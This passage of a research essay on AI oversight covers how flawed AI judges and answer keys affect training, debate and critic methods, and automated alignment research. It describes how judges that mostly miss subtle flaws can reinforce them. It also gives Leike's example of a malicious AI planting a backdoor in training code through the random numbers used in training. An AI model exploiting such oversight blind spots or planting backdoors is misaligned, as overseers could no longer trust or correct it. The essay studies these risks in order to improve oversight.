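These figures apply only if the system produces the same mix of work whatever the judge does. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected that choosing the research that looks most promising to reviewers also favours research that fools them. Another replied that it is very unclear how serious this would be for alignment research. The effect should be strongest when developers train the system on the judge's verdicts, because training changes what the system produces.

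### What a flawed reward teaches

Chen and colleagues tested how mistakes in an answer key affect a model trained on it. They rewarded a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model whenever its answer was in the key. They compared a key written by a 14-billion-parameter model with a reference key and kept everything else the same.

One task was to name a whole number that met a condition, such as lying between 20 and 80 and being divisible by 3 or 5. The exact set of right answers was known, and the model-written key contained 92.6% of them and few wrong ones. On new conditions, the model's accuracy rose from 88.8% before training to 95.3% with the model-written key and 97.2% with the exact key. The flawed key therefore produced about three-quarters of the improvement that the exact key did. The exact key did better in all six pairs of runs, though by only 0.1 points in one pair.

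The other task was to give a word with a particular meaning, using WordNet as the reference. The model-written answer key contained only half of WordNet's answers. Training on it produced a score of 72.6%, compared with 91.1% for training on the WordNet key.

This larger loss is much less certain. The researchers scored both models against WordNet, which leaves out some synonyms and which one of the models had trained on. If 70% of the other model's "wrong" answers were actually right, but only 10% of the WordNet-trained model's were, the gap would shrink to less than one point. Chen and colleagues present this as a case where some of the gap remains, but they can't rule out a reversal because nobody has checked the disputed answers by hand.

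In one experiment, a weaker model's supervision lowered a stronger model's score. When Chen and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model on the same 14-billion-parameter model's key, its score fell from 74.0% to 70.1%. This result has the same problem with WordNet and comes from only three runs.

Omitting correct answers from the key did less harm than Chen and colleagues had predicted. The trained models kept giving correct answers that the key omitted, and their answers were no less varied than those of models trained on the full list. The researchers attribute most of the damage to wrong answers that the key accepted. If they are right, a judge that passes flawed work may do more harm in training than one that rejects some sound work, but they did not test the two kinds of error separately.

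#### Evidence that training tolerates errors

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026), Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion. They used rewards from different AI judges to train Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions, each with a checklist of requirements. Three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then scored the trained models and also served as the standard for measuring each judge's accuracy.

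A judge that agreed more with these three did not always produce a better model. gpt-oss-20b agreed with them more than Grok 4.20 did, but the model it trained scored 0.37 on one set of medical questions, while the model Grok trained scored 0.46. Another judge, Gemma 4 26B, came within 0.01 of the best result on average and delivered 95% of the available improvement, at a grading cost 98.8% lower than that of the leading models.

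The study's findings are more mixed than its title suggests. After training with a very weak judge, the smallest model scored well below where it had started. Training also failed when Qwen3 8B judged its own work, even though its judgments agreed fairly well with those of the leading models (F1 of about 0.76). The researchers do not explain this failure.

The study provides little evidence about subtle flaws and omissions. Every judge used checklists of what to look for, so a fault that no checklist mentioned could not affect the reward. The leading models used the same checklists to score the results. If they missed the same faults as the judge used in training, the trained model could produce more of those faults without its score falling. Two people checked 50 of Opus's verdicts and found no errors, but that is too few to rule out rare mistakes, and checking verdicts would not reveal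 what the checklists left out.

#### Random and systematic errors

The effect of a judge's errors on training should depend on whether they are random. Suppose a model in training produces the mix of work from the filtering example and gets a reward of 1 when the judge accepts its work and 0 otherwise. The table shows the average rewards under two judges that both catch half of all flaws and wrongly reject 5% of sound work. One misses flaws at random, while the other misses mostly subtle ones.

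| Work | Judge that misses flaws at random | Judge that misses mostly subtle flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Visibly flawed | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Subtly flawed | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Average over all work | 0.86 | 0.86 |

These judges are equally accurate by any overall measure. With the first judge, subtly flawed work earns a much lower reward than average, so training discourages it. Random errors make learning slower and noisier, but training still moves the model in the right direction.

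With the second judge, subtly flawed work scores 0.90, above the average of 0.86. Common training methods reinforce answers that score above their group's average, so at first this judge would tend to reinforce subtly flawed work. Once visible flaws became rare, the average would rise above 0.90 and training would start to discourage subtle flaws, but only weakly, because sound work would score just 0.05 higher.

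Even that small advantage can disappear. Two of the eight judges of clinical notes flagged notes with omissions slightly less often than sound ones. These differences may be due to chance, but training a model on such a judge's verdicts would not teach it to include the missing facts. If a judge prefers a feature of flawed work, training could make the problem steadily worse. Ebadian and colleagues found that models sometimes chose flawed experiments because their details looked rigorous.

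This may be why agreement was an unreliable guide to training results in the study by Plesner and colleagues, but they did not examine which errors mattered. Chen and colleagues tested systematic errors, since a wrong answer in a key earns a reward every time, but did not compare them with random errors. A direct test would be to train one model with a flawed key and another with an exact key whose verdicts are reversed at random, matching the rates of both kinds of error. If the first model did clearly worse, that would show that the pattern of errors matters as well as their number.

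### How a named fault helps a weaker overseer

An overseer doesn't have to understand a whole piece of work to confirm a specific fault in it. She may not be able to follow a 50-page proof, but she can check whether a number found by a critic contradicts one of its claims. When a critic finds such a counterexample, she can benefit from its greater ability without having to trust it.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-step method, built around this idea, for comparing models on questions that are too hard for people to write or grade reliably.

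1. A model writes a question and its own answer. The question is used only if the other models fail to find a valid fault in either.
2. A second model answers the question.
3. The model that wrote the question either accepts that answer or names a specific fault in it, with evidence.
4. Other models judge the alleged fault, sometimes after a debate about it. If they disagree, people decide.

Under one method, an answer counts as correct if no critic has found a fault that holds up when checked. Marro and colleagues used this method to rank eight models in mathematics. The rankings were stable and correlated with scores on ordinary benchmarks.

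The method directly handles one kind of omission, where an answer is too obscure to verify because it skips an important step or doesn't define a symbol. A critic can object to this, and if the judges agree, the answer fails even if its conclusion is true. The author therefore has to supply what is missing, and the critic doesn't have to work out what it should have been.

This works when the reader needs the missing part to follow the work. It would not help with the clindamycin note, because a reader can follow the note without knowing about the allergy. A critic would have to find the allergy in the transcript before it had evidence that a clinician could check in seconds.

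A critic can point out that a fact is missing from a finite transcript, but other omissions are harder to demonstrate. If a study lacks a control group, a critic can say so, but people may disagree about whether the study needed one. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits fields where critics can prove errors with short, checkable evidence, and that in some fields they can't.

They also state that surviving criticism does not prove that an answer is correct. If all the critics miss a fault, the answer passes. Unanimous judges can be wrong too, as the nine-model panel described earlier sometimes was. The method is therefore better suited to comparing models than to deciding whether a particular answer is safe to use.

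#### When nobody can find the faulty step

Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, also relies on named faults. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge decides which is right. A complex argument breaks down into smaller claims, and the opponent attacks the weakest one, so the judge has to assess only that claim. In theory, this lets the judge settle questions she couldn't answer alone. Early experiments with human debaters had mixed results, according to Saunders and colleagues.

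In 2020, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The honest debater may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong, but she can only guess which step to attack, with a 1% chance of being right. If she guesses wrong, the judge can't tell the flawed argument from a sound one.

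The error is technically one of commission, since one of the steps is false. But for the overseer it is much like an omission, because nobody can identify the false step.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to address this problem. One AI system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and a second, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover may then argue that the probability for one claim is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

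The estimator doesn't have to find the false step. In the example, it could give each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. To win, the prover would have to show that a particular estimate is wrong, but it can't identify the false step either.

The drawback is that some sound arguments also fail. A prover whose argument has 100 true steps would face the same estimates and might be unable to show that any single step deserves 100% instead of 99%. The theoretical guarantee therefore applies only if the honest side can find an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences, and some true conclusions may have no such argument.

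The approach could in principle also apply to omissions. A prover defending a study might have to include the claim "no other explanation fits these results", and the estimator could give it a low probability without naming an alternative. But this would help only if the estimator could tell complete work from incomplete work. A model that did this as poorly as the judges of clinical notes would give the claim about the same probability in both cases.

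### Automated alignment research

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Leike proposed building an AI system that does most of this research while people focus on evaluating the results. The system would only need to be safe and capable enough for that job. It would not have to reveal every flaw it knew about if people had other ways to find them.

Optimists have good arguments for this plan. Leike points out that if nobody can evaluate alignment research, human researchers have the same problem, because someone who found a solution could not convince anyone else that it worked. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* argues that today's models are already capable and well aligned, so people can use them to monitor the next generation. If each generation were only slightly more capable than its overseers, they would never face a very large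 gap in capability.

Small steps between generations would help less with a blind spot that every generation shares. In several of the experiments above, newer or larger models did better on omissions but still handled them worse than errors of commission. A series of overseers could therefore improve steadily and still let through the faults they all tend to miss.

How much the asymmetry matters depends on the research. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. If a researcher claims that a filter blocks every harmful request, a single harmful request that gets through disproves the claim, and anyone can check that it got through. AI critics can search for such cases on a large scale.

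Experiments are harder to evaluate because a result can be accurate without supporting the conclusion. Ebadian and colleagues developed their test of flawed experiment designs partly for this reason. They argue that alignment research often depends on scientific judgement about what to measure, and that models need to recognise poor designs before anyone runs the experiments.

The hardest claims to evaluate are probably claims that something is absent, such as "this model has no hidden goal" or "we have considered every way this could fail". A single counterexample would refute them, but failing to find one proves little. In Leike's example, a malicious AI system writes training code and plants a backdoor by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible would read the code and find nothing wrong.

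Subtle flaws are especially dangerous when a conclusion depends on many results. Wentworth describes a product made by 100 workers that fails if any of them makes a mistake. Suppose the case for releasing an AI system rests on ten independent research results and needs all ten to be sound. The table shows how likely that is, given the mix of work from the filtering example.

| Judging | Share of accepted work that is sound | Chance that all ten results are sound |
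|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 11% |
| Judge catches 90% of visible flaws and 10% of subtle ones | 88.4% | 29% |
| Judge catches 90% of visible flaws and 50% of subtle ones | 92.7% | 47% |
| Judge catches every visible flaw and 10% of subtle ones | 89.4% | 33% |

Filtering helps a great deal, which supports the optimists. But once a judge catches most visible flaws, catching the rest helps little, and getting better at detecting subtle flaws helps much more. In real research, missed flaws can do less harm than this suggests, because later experiments expose some mistakes and not every flaw changes the conclusion, but they can also do more harm if the same blind spot affects several results.

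Wentworth does not rule out delegating most alignment work to AI, though he doesn't expect it to succeed in most cases. Leike thinks developers must show that each new system is aligned instead of presuming it from experience with earlier ones. They disagree partly about how often expert reviewers would miss a serious flaw in AI-written research, which researchers could measure.

Leike suggests making AI outputs deliberately worse in specific ways and testing whether people notice with different kinds of AI help. For alignment research, the planted faults should include missing controls and unstated assumptions as well as false statements, and most of the work under review should be sound. Reviewers would also have to know the field well. Such a test could show which kinds of research people can safely delegate now, though it would cover only the kinds of flaw someone thought to plant.
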